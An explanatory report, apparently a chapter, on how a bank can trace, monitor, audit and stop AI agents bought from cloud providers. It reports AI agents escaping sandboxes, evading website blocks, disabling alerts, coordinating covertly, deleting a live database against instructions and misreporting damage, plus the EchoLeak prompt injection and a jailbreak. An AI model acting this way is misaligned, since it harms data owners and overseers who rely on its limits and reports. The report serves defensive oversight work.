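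Developers could also show the details to outside auditors who agree to keep them confidential, so competitors would not learn them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to examine a model's internals and development records, and that technical, physical and legal protections can keep the risk of leaks low. An auditor could read the full reasoning for a sample of requests, inspect the list of active classifiers and check whether any of them act without notice.

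Outside evaluators already have some of this access. Anthropic gives them different versions of its models, including some without the usual safety training, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tested how well Mythos 5's reasoning can be monitored. But the evaluations in a system card describe a model around the time of its release, and Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards two days after launch and again in August. To answer the bank's question about its overdraft advice, an auditor would need continuing access and a dated record of changes. The bank would also need the right to put that question to the auditor, because a confidential report to the developer wouldn't help the bank explain the advice to its customer.

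## Monitoring agents that take actions

If the bank's assistant gives a customer wrong advice about an overdraft fee, she may still check it before she does anything. An agent acts by itself, so if the bank lets one handle complaints about fees, with tools that look up accounts, write letters and issue refunds, it has to monitor the agent's actions as well as its words.

A series of permitted steps can do harm even when no single step would, so a check that examines one call at a time could miss it. The agent may read accounts and send letters, but it should never send one customer's transactions to another. Forty €15 refunds to the same person in a week are not routine, even though a single one is.

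Where earlier models had given up, one of OpenAI's long-running models spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions that blocked outside access, then used it to upload work to GitHub, a code-sharing site. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's redesigned monitoring follows the direction of a whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary.

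### One refund, step by step

A trace links all the steps of a task. Each entry includes an identifier for the task and another for the step that led to it, so software can put model calls and tool calls in order even when they come from different systems. OpenTelemetry's common names also help software do this.

Suppose a customer called Anna Keller complains that the bank charged her the €15 overdraft fee twice:

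| Step | What the trace should record | What could stop the task here |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the complaint and plans the task | Prompt, model version, version of the bank's instructions | An input filter |
| The agent looks up an account | Search terms, the login and permission it used, the account it opened | A rule that the account must belong to the signed-in customer |
| The model decides that a refund is due | The transactions it read and its decision | A comparison with the fee table |
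| The agent drafts a letter | The text and where the agent saved it | An output filter or a human reader; nothing has left the bank |
| The agent issues the refund | Amount, receiving account, any approval, payment reference | A spending limit or a human approver, before the money moves |
| The agent sends the letter | Recipient and delivery status | A check that the recipient owns the account in the letter |

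Now suppose the agent searches by name and opens the account of a different Anna Keller, who paid an overdraft fee in March and another in April. The model mistakes the second fee for a duplicate. The agent refunds €15 to the wrong Anna Keller and sends the right one a polite letter that lists the other customer's transactions.

The agent had permission for every call, and every call succeeded. In the invocation log, the letter would match the account data in the prompt. To find the mistake, an investigator needs a record linking the signed-in customer to the account the agent opened. The rule in the second row, which needs no AI, would have prevented the mistake.

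The trace should also hold the results the tools returned, because the agent's own report may be wrong. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests in which models invented replacement records without telling the user. If the agent reports that it refunded the fee, the bank should look for the payment system's reference number.

### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell

The three cloud platforms sell similar sets of tools for agents:

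| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of agents | AWS Agent Registry | Agent 365 | Agent Registry |
| Separate logins | AgentCore Identity | Entra Agent ID | Agent identities in Google Cloud's access system |
| Traces | CloudWatch | Foundry and Azure Monitor | Cloud Trace |
| Automated scoring | AgentCore Evaluations | Foundry evaluations | Agent evaluation |
| Check before an action | Rules at a gateway | Approval for connected tools; a security check in Copilot Studio | Confirmation set by the programmer |
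| Ways to stop an agent | Deny its tool calls or end its session | Disable its login | Remove its permissions |

Giving each agent a separate login closes part of the identity gap and lets the bank block the refund agent without blocking the letter agent. But disabling a login doesn't reverse payments the agent has already made, and it may not take effect immediately, because access tokens that the system has already issued can remain valid for a while.

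#### Amazon's gateway

Amazon has put most of its checks in a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) introduced Policy, a feature that intercepts each tool call passing through the gateway and allows or blocks it. Policy became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS News Feed's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes policy evaluations preview and more* (2025).

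The bank can describe a rule in ordinary language, and AWS converts it into Cedar, a language for access rules. A limit on refunds might look like this in simplified form:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 50 };
```

The converted rule limits each refund to €50, so the gateway refuses a €51 refund unless another rule permits it. As Amazon points out, the rule runs outside the agent's code, so a prompt injection that manipulates the model can't rewrite it. But someone at the bank should read the converted rule, because it doesn't limit how many refunds the agent can issue.

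In June 2026, AWS added its Guardrails filters to the gateway, where they check an agent's actions for prompt injection, harmful content and exposure of sensitive data. AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds three new layers of agent knowledge* (2026) reports that the gateway makes "deterministic" decisions based on set thresholds. The same score therefore always produces the same decision, but a classifier can still give a harmless letter a bad score.

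#### Approvals at Microsoft and Google

By default, a Foundry agent waits for approval from the client's application before it uses a tool connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. A programmer can write the application to approve everything, so the default doesn't guarantee that a person has reviewed each request.

Copilot Studio can send an agent's planned action to Microsoft Defender, or to another company's security software, before the tool runs. In the design that Microsoft announced in September 2025, the security software has one second to block the action. If it doesn't respond in time, the agent goes ahead. Like Azure's content filters, this check lets everything through when it fails, whereas a bank would want a failed check to block payments.

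Google's Agent Development Kit lets a programmer require confirmation before an agent uses a particular tool. The programmer can also limit this to certain requests, such as refunds above a set amount.

Microsoft's security alerts cover less of what agents do. *Defender for AI services* (Swift, 2025) lists misuse of tools and unintended actions among the risks. It also supplies a program that safely triggers alerts for jailbreaks, phishing links and suspicious calling software, so that clients can test whether the alerts arrive. An agent that confuses two customers with the same name and refunds the wrong one would not trigger any of these three alerts.

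### Scoring a finished task, or approving an action

Automated scoring usually begins after the agent has finished. Another model reads the trace and rates it, for example on whether the agent chose the right tool and reached the customer's goal. AWS launched Evaluations with 13 built-in measures of qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, according to Constellation Research's *AWS adds AI agent policy, evaluation tools to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Scoring at this stage doesn't delay the customer, and the scorer can see how the whole task turned out, but it comes too late to stop an action such as a refund.

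How much that matters depends on how quickly the bank scores the agent's traces. Suppose the agent issues 10,000 refunds a day, or about seven a minute. If the bank scores traces overnight, a fault that appears in the morning can affect thousands of refunds. If it scores each trace within ten minutes, about 70 refunds go out before the first bad score arrives, and more go out while somebody decides what to do.

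Requiring approval before each refund can prevent the first bad one, but it takes staff time. If an agent issues 10,000 refunds a day and each takes two minutes to approve, the bank would need 333 hours of review a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If only 5% of refunds exceed €50 and the bank reviews just those, two people can review almost all of them. The other 9,500 go out without review, and an agent that issued the maximum of €50 each time would pay out €475,000 in a day. If those refunds normally average €15, they total about €142,500, so a daily cap of €200,000 on them would leave room for a busy day and stop the agent well before it reached €475,000.

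People also get used to approving actions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those actions were probably fine, so this doesn't prove the users were careless. But a clerk who has found nothing wrong in the last 500 refunds is unlikely to study the next one closely.

Anthropic responded by letting a second model make most of these decisions. In Anthropic's own tests, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. If it had the same error rates on the bank's 10,000 refunds, and ten of those refunds were wrong, it would stop about eight of the ten along with 40 correct ones. A clerk could check those 48 in about an hour and a half. However, the error rates come from programming work, and the sample of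 52 cases is very small.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for its own staff. Employees who use its Codex programming agent generally have to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially dangerous operations and refers them back to the user, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The bank can choose a check for each action based on how easily it could undo that action. It can score drafts after the agent writes them, since a bad draft does no harm until someone sends it. If a €15 refund goes to the wrong account, the bank might recover the money or accept the loss. But it can't undo the disclosure once a customer has read a stranger's bank statement, so it has to check the recipient before the letter goes out.

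#### Testing a new agent without moving money

AWS also lets clients compare two versions of an agent by splitting live traffic between them. If the agent pays refunds, the untested version will pay real refunds. It would be safer to start with AWS's batch evaluation, which runs on a fixed set of examples.

OpenAI describes a more realistic test, in which a new model continues a recorded task from a point in the recording while a separate language model simulates the tools' responses. The bank could replay last month's complaints this way, with a simulated refund system. However, inconsistent responses could reveal to the new model that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently.

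OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for and found that, unexpectedly, they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The bank could therefore use a replay to choose between two agents, but it shouldn't treat the failure rate in the replay as a forecast of the rate in real use.

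### Actions the tools don't record

An agent doesn't appear on a platform's list unless somebody registers it or the platform discovers it. An employee could run an agent on a laptop under her own login, and the bank's records would show her, not the agent, opening the files. AWSInsider reports that AWS's tools for improving agents also work with agents outside AWS. The client still has to send AWS those agents' traces.

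Similarly, the gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. If a programmer gives the refund agent a direct connection to the payments database, the gateway can't enforce the €50 rule on refunds made that way. The bank can prevent this by configuring the database to accept only the gateway's login.

Traces also tend to stop where another company's systems begin. Suppose the agent asks a printing firm to post the letter, and the firm uses its own agent to correct the address. The bank's trace holds its request and the firm's reply, "accepted". The bank can't see that the firm's agent changed the address unless the firm shares its records. The same is true when a model provider runs a tool, such as a web search, on its own servers and returns only the result.

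Reviewing each agent's trace separately can also miss cooperation between agents. In July 2026, OpenAI research models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that should have been separate had left each other messages by writing files to an internal service for software packages. Writing such a file might look like routine work in a single agent's trace.

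An agent with broad permissions may switch off the monitoring. In one case at OpenAI, which involved no attack, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. The bank can prevent this by denying its agents permission to change their own logs or alerts.

### EchoLeak: a leak the client could hardly see

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an employee an email containing a prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read that email along with the company's documents and pass confidential information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything.

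Copilot had permission to read the email and the documents, and it was supposed to answer the question. The harm came from combining these actions. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the researchers got past it.

During an attack, the employee would have seen an ordinary-looking answer. Her company's security team would have had the email in her mailbox and an audit log of the files Copilot had opened, but nothing to show that the email was the cause. Only Microsoft could have followed the whole sequence, because it ran both the filter and the model.

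Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before the disclosure and said that no customers had been affected. A client could have checked this against its Copilot audit log, but the fault that Korman reported in July meant that entries could be missing. A log with no sign of a leak would therefore have been weak evidence that nothing had leaked.

### Replit: an instruction that wasn't a permission

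The following month, an agent made by Replit, a company whose service writes and runs software for its users, deleted a live database containing real records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The user, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was trying out the service and posting about it as he went. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission.

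Most of the details come from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Replit then began separating its agents' development databases from live ones.

Lemkin could read the agent's messages, but he learned of the deletion only after it had happened. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. A client that relied on the agent's account of the damage might have given up on recoverable records.

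His instruction was text in a prompt, which a model may fail to follow, and Replit's systems still allowed the agent to change the live database. A perfect trace would have explained the deletion but not prevented it. The agent could have made the same mistake without losing any data if its login had lacked permission to change the database, or if the command had waited for Lemkin's approval.

### The Medicare files: 84 days to an email

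OpenAI took far longer to notice an intrusion by one of its own agents. In June 2026, its researchers used an internal model to research public spending on medicines. The agent tried a statistics website run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The site blocked it repeatedly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agent got round the blocks on 18 June and reached non-public files.

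OpenAI discovered this during a review in August and emailed the agency on 10 September. It therefore took 44 to 74 of the 84 days to discover the problem, and the remaining 10 to 40 to tell the agency. Better detection would have shortened only the time to discovery.

The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. Services Australia reported the matter to the national cyber security centre five days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes emails and text messages that suggest delays in Canberra.

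OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The agency said the agent had also written files to an internal server, a claim that was still under investigation when Tom's Hardware reported it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's chief executive had acknowledged that the company's procedures weren't good enough.

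Services Australia wasn't OpenAI's client and had no right to the agent's trace. It had its own website's records, which showed the visits from outside. If the bank's agent did something similar to another company, the bank would probably hold the best record of the task, and the other company would depend on the bank to find the problem and report it.

### What OpenAI monitors now

By September, OpenAI had become much faster at detecting such behaviour, at least in its own research. On 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, long enough for an agent to issue about 1,000 refunds at the bank's rate.

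OpenAI has since built Control Room, which stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It would have saved little time on 20 September unless a person or software had also given the order sooner. Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the systems serving outside customers already have their own means of taking down a model.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the layers of the company's internal monitoring. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, which look for patterns in the model's internal state. The layers above are a model that reviews the traffic, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. A client can copy most of these layers using its own traces, but not the probes.

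OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes how the company monitors customers' use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its most capable models in most internal and external uses, and in all internal uses that involve tools. Since the full coverage of tool use is for internal uses, a client can't assume that it extends to the bank's refund agent.

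For released models, OpenAI relies on the model's training, classifiers that can block a request, and investigation afterwards. AI agents and human reviewers look for users involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or distillation, and for misbehaviour by the model itself. 日本時事新聞 adds that OpenAI can combine evidence from several accounts. Neither news report gives a detection rate, or a time limit for telling a client that its agent has done something wrong.

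OpenAI admits that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that findings from its own researchers' work may not apply elsewhere. Most of its examples involve agents that get round a restriction or use someone else's credentials. The refund to the wrong Anna Keller involves neither, and OpenAI doesn't know which Anna Keller had signed in.

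## What a client can change, stop or demand

The table lists several ways the bank can stop its agent from refunding the wrong Anna Keller, in rough order of speed. The fastest ones also stop a lot of legitimate work. The times in the last three rows are estimates because they depend mostly on the bank's own procedures.

| Action | Who can take it | How soon it works | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
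| Revoke a key | An administrator of the cloud account | Usually seconds or minutes | Everything that uses the key |
| Cap requests or spending | An engineer or a billing administrator | At once for request limits, minutes to hours for spending | Legitimate requests above the cap |
| Tighten a filter | Anyone with permission to edit it | Minutes | More honest customers get blocked |
| Remove a tool | The agent's programmers | Minutes | Every task that needs the tool |
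| Roll back to an earlier version | Programmers, while the provider still offers it | Hours | Improvements made since then |
| Switch to another model | Programmers and the bank's risk staff | Minutes to change, weeks to test | Instructions and filters tuned to the old model |
| End the service | Senior managers and lawyers | Months | The whole assistant, unless a replacement is ready |

### Revoking a key

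An administrator can deactivate a long-term Bedrock key and reactivate it later, replace its secret, or delete it, according to AWS's *Handle compromised long-term and short-term Amazon Bedrock API keys*. These actions require ordinary AWS credentials, so a thief who has only the Bedrock key can't reactivate it.

Short-term keys expire after 12 hours at most, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work*. At the rate of the Jet Night theft, a thief could still make about 750,000 calls in that time. The administrator can end access sooner with a rule that rejects every session started before a chosen time, but AWS's sample rule blocks everything those sessions do, including work unrelated to AI.

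She can also block all use of keys, which takes two rules because Bedrock has two endpoints. AWS's instructions for a compromised key give the rule for `bedrock-runtime`, but *Control permissions for generating and using Amazon Bedrock API keys* says that `bedrock-mantle` needs its own. If the bank copied only the first rule, the thief could keep using `bedrock-mantle`, which has no invocation logs.

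### Capping what the account can spend

Clients can set a monthly cap on what a project spends on Google's Agent Platform. Once estimated costs pass the cap, Google pauses new requests and lets those in progress finish. Google says caps on AI services take effect within minutes, and the client pays for anything spent in the meantime.

The cap ends automatically on the first day of the next month, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. If a thief used up the bank's budget on the 30th and nobody replaced the key, the thief's calls would work again on the 1st. An administrator can lift the cap sooner, but it won't trigger again that month unless she raises the amount. Service can take up to an hour to recover, and up to 75,000 requests could fail in that time at the assistant's daytime rate.

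OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a similar cap, which a client can set for a single project. The bank could limit its data scientists' spending without risk to the customer assistant. But clients depend on OpenAI to keep the feature working. In the OpenAI forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one client reported that the controls had disappeared and that a project with a $1,000 cap had spent $1,800. Another user replied that OpenAI had removed working caps about a year earlier.

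Bedrock clients have had to build their own hard stop. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* gives code that blocks a team's access when its budget runs out. The block can come late because AWS updates its budget figures at most three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. The Jet Night supplier ran up nearly $1 million in less than eight hours. The sample code names only `bedrock-runtime` actions, so a program with permission to use `bedrock-mantle` could continue making requests after the block.

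A client can stop spending faster by calculating costs from its invocation logs. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* estimates that such a system costs about $15.50 a month to run. The software company Jamf also built one. According to HKU SPACE's *Tokenomics at scale*, Jamf's system prices any unrecognised model at the highest rate, so that use of a newly released model still counts towards the limit.

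In December 2026, AWS announced Bedrock Gateway, which lets administrators set a dollar limit for each user or group (ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026)). Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026) reported that the feature was still in closed testing. It should work well for employees, but the bank's customers share one service account, so the bank would still have to enforce any limit per customer in its own application.

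### Changing the filter, the tools or the model

Tightening a Bedrock filter may take two steps. A numbered version of a guardrail never changes, so if the assistant calls version 3, someone has to publish version 4 and a programmer has to switch the assistant to it.

Removing the refund tool stops the refunds and leaves the rest of the agent working. The bank should edit the agent's instructions at the same time, or the agent may keep promising refunds it can no longer pay.

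The bank can roll back quickly if it has kept the old set-up and its test results. It can always restore its own earlier instructions, but it can restore an earlier model only until the provider retires it. Switching to a different model may require changing only one line of code, but the new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the bank has to test the assistant as if it were new.

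AWS's planned routing feature would automatically choose a model for each request based on the request's difficulty. ITPro reports that early tests cut costs by 40% to 50% compared with always using the most capable model in a family. A bank that turned it on would have several models answering overdraft questions and would need to test each one.

### What stays with the provider

The developer decides how to train the model, and a client can't undo that training. Some platforms let clients adjust a model with their own examples, which changes its behaviour slightly.

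Clients also can't reduce a model's built-in refusals. AWS warns that refusal rates on Fable 5 are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models and tells clients to treat a refusal as a normal outcome in their software. If the safeguards stop an answer partway, the client pays for the part already written.

Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that this safety margin was much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch. A programmer at the bank who asks Fable to look for flaws in the bank's own login page will sometimes be blocked as a result. The bank can send the request to another model, but it can't change the classifiers' threshold.

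Providers also set retirement dates for models. In 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model, and AWS promised at least six months' notice on Bedrock. Sixty days is short for a bank that needs several weeks to test a replacement and several more to get it approved.

The terms of use can change too. AWS introduced its data storage setting for Fable in June, at the same time as the model. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that anyone with the right key could change a client's storage policy before the client's security team knew the option existed. It also noted that AWS had not explained how clients would find out if the storage requirements changed for a model they already used.

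Finally, the provider can suspend the account, as Le found on Azure, or withdraw a model from everyone.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

AWS (2026) announced on 9 June that clients could use Fable 5 through Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS. Three days later, the US government issued an export control order that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

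About four hours later, AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the notice on an outage-tracking site, gives the time as 01:26 UTC, which was 3:26 on Saturday morning in Frankfurt.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic called the finding minor. Every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

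The cause and dates are well supported, since Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* included AWS's statement and news agencies later confirmed that the restrictions had ended. It is harder to judge whether the danger justified the order, because the government's letter gave no details and the public account of the flaw comes mainly from Anthropic, which had an interest in defending its product.

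The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, a little over 18 days after the order. The restored service included a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

The list of Regions offering Fable 5 on Bedrock had also changed. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model in five Regions, including Ireland and Tokyo, but no longer in Stockholm, one of the original two. Calls through `bedrock-mantle` failed everywhere the tester tried. A bank whose software called Fable in Stockholm would still have been unable to use it there after news reports of its return.

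A tested fallback would have helped the bank here, but its logs, filters and alerts would have made no difference. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a bank that had already approved one of them for the same work could have switched that night. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* noted that clients that had permitted data storage to use Fable still had the permission switched on after the model became unavailable.

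A future order might let a provider keep serving some users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. The bank knows its employees' nationalities, but its shared service account doesn't pass them on.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

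The AI Act reserves its strictest rules for "high-risk" uses, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness but generally not answering questions about fees. Suppose the bank also uses Claude in a tool that scores loan applicants.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the client. The tools covered so far help with each duty, up to a point:

| Duty | What the tools supply | What may be missing |
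|---|---|---|
| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it | Dashboards, alerts and approval steps | The model's full reasoning; error rates on the bank's own cases |
| Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions | Metrics, logs and automated scoring | A standard for what counts as a wrong score |
| Suspend use if there is reason to think the system poses a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities | Several ways to switch it off | A reliable way to discover the risk |
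| Keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, if they are under the client's control | Storage that the client rents | Logs that the platform never produced |

Three matching articles apply to the provider of the high-risk system. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risks and monitor how it works. Article 13 requires instructions that explain the system's accuracy, its limits and how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, overrule it and stop it.

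A company that builds a high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider, so if the bank builds the loan tool itself, it has both sets of duties. Anthropic, as the supplier of a general-purpose model, has lighter duties, which include documenting what the model can and can't do. Article 25 also requires the bank and the suppliers of the tool's components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. This requirement gives the bank a legal basis for asking about classifier changes, though the Act doesn't explicitly entitle it to the model's full reasoning.

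The EU has postponed the rules on credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028.

#### Complying on paper

A bank could meet much of the EU AI Act's logging requirements without being able to judge the model. For credit scoring, Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain. A bank might keep six months of records showing when its tool called Claude, under which login and how many tokens it used, and argue that it had kept the required logs, even though they wouldn't show why the tool rejected a nurse with a steady income.

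The duty to keep logs also applies only to logs "under their control". A client that calls Claude only through `bedrock-mantle` may have no invocation logs to keep, and a client with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may keep records it can't read.

Human oversight can be just as weak. The bank could appoint a trained credit officer, give her the authority to overrule the tool and show her 300 recommendations a day, each with a fluent summary of the reasons. She could approve them all without being able to tell which summaries left out the real reason. It would be better to have her assess a random sample of applications before she sees the tool's answers. The bank could then measure how often she and the tool disagree and check which was right.

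Under Article 26, a bank or other financial institution can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. Those rules are demanding, but regulators didn't write them to test whether a language model's explanation matches its decision.

### What DORA lets a bank demand

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers their contracts for technology services, whether or not AI is involved, so a bank doesn't have to wait until 2027 to use it.

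Every such contract must state where the supplier processes data, what help it gives in an incident and how either side can end the agreement. If the service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 also requires the contract to give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. The supplier must report developments that could materially affect the service, and the contract must provide a transition period long enough for the bank to move elsewhere. The bank itself assesses whether a customer assistant supports such a function, so it may not have these rights.

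The platforms can meet these demands more easily for data centres than for models. DORA covers security, continuity and data integrity, so an audit could confirm that the assistant was available 99.9% of the time and that its records were encrypted, even if it gave every customer the wrong overdraft fee.

The bank's audit may also not reach Anthropic, the company that could explain a change in the model's behaviour. When the bank uses Claude through Bedrock, its contract is with AWS, not Anthropic, so the arrangement that keeps the bank's data away from Anthropic probably keeps its auditors away too.

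EU regulators supervise some suppliers directly. Their first list of critical technology providers, published in November 2025, included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

A transition period wouldn't have helped in June either. Anthropic had to comply with the order immediately, whatever its contracts said.

### How organisations use these controls

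Few surveys of AI governance ask whether anyone checks the model's answers, but McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), which surveyed 1,491 people in July 2024, did. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said that employees reviewed all of its output before use, and a similar share said that employees reviewed 20% or less. Each answer is one person's impression of a whole company, and the data are more than two years old, but they suggest that practices varied widely.

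The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed about 120 firms for *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services* (2024). About 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to the use of models from outside suppliers.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of the 13% whose AI models or applications had been breached, 97% lacked proper controls on access to AI. The 97% figure is weak evidence about companies in general, because it comes from only 78 organisations, all of which had been breached.

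Delta Air Lines built a switch that blocks an agent's traffic within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). This is one of the few reported controls that respond to how the AI behaves instead of how people use it. Delta had to build the switch itself, and its agents still work under human supervision. Cox Automotive said at re:Invent that it had paused its wider AI rollout to build identity controls and guardrails. Amazon chose both companies to speak there, so they are probably well ahead of the average client.

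Cost seems to have pushed many other companies to act. ITPro reports that Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped its employees' use. A company that sets a spending cap learns who uses AI most, but not whether the AI's answers are right.

### Proposed remedies and what they cost

#### Stronger contracts

The bank could ask for a contract that requires the provider to give notice of changes to classifiers, a dated list of past changes, and, if it suspends the bank's account, a copy of the request that triggered the suspension. This is the cheapest remedy, since it mostly costs lawyers' time, but it depends on bargaining power. A large bank can cite DORA and threaten to take its business elsewhere, while a small company usually has to accept the standard online terms. A contract can give the bank compensation or a right to leave, but it can't keep a model available when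 a government orders its withdrawal.

#### Independent auditors

If two specialists each charged €1,500 a day, a ten-week audit of the developer's systems would cost €150,000. The detailed rules under DORA allow financial firms to pool their audits, so ten banks could pay €15,000 each. The developer would also have to spend staff time on the audit, which would need repeating because safeguards change after a model's release.

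In December, AWS announced Assurance, a service that collects evidence for compliance reviews, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026). The service could make it cheaper to audit the bank's own controls. An auditor would still have to check the evidence independently, because AWS supplies both the service and the records.

#### Several suppliers

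A second supplier helps only if it offers a different model. In June, Fable became unavailable on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a bank that had arranged to buy it from two clouds would have lost it on both. A second American developer might not be enough for the most capable models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

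The main drawback of keeping a second model as a backup is duplicated work. If a bank needs six weeks to tune, test and approve its assistant on one model, it needs roughly another six for the second, and more time whenever either model changes. The bank also has to send the second model some real traffic, or it may not discover faults until it needs the model.

#### Self-hosted open-weight models

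A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read the model's full reasoning and keep the same version for as long as it likes. No supplier can change the classifiers or switch the model off remotely. Amazon released such a model, Ergo, in December 2026. Clients can use it on Bedrock or on their own servers, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026).

The bank would lose some capability with Ergo. In Amazon's own programming test, Ergo solved 65.4% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%, according to Valora Analitik. Ergo therefore failed more than twice as often, but Opus took about 3.5 times as long and cost about ten times as much per task. The test is weak evidence of how well either model would explain an overdraft.

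On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. If a typical request has 1,840 input tokens and 212 output tokens, the assistant's million daily requests would cost about $2,480 a day, or roughly $900,000 a year. If the bank ran the model itself, it would pay for machines and staff instead. Five engineers would barely be enough to cover nights and weekends, and at an assumed $130,000 each they would cost $650,000 a year. Self-hosting would save money only if the machines cost less than about $250,000 a year.

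The bank would also have to run its own filters and look for misuse itself, because no platform would be monitoring the traffic for it.
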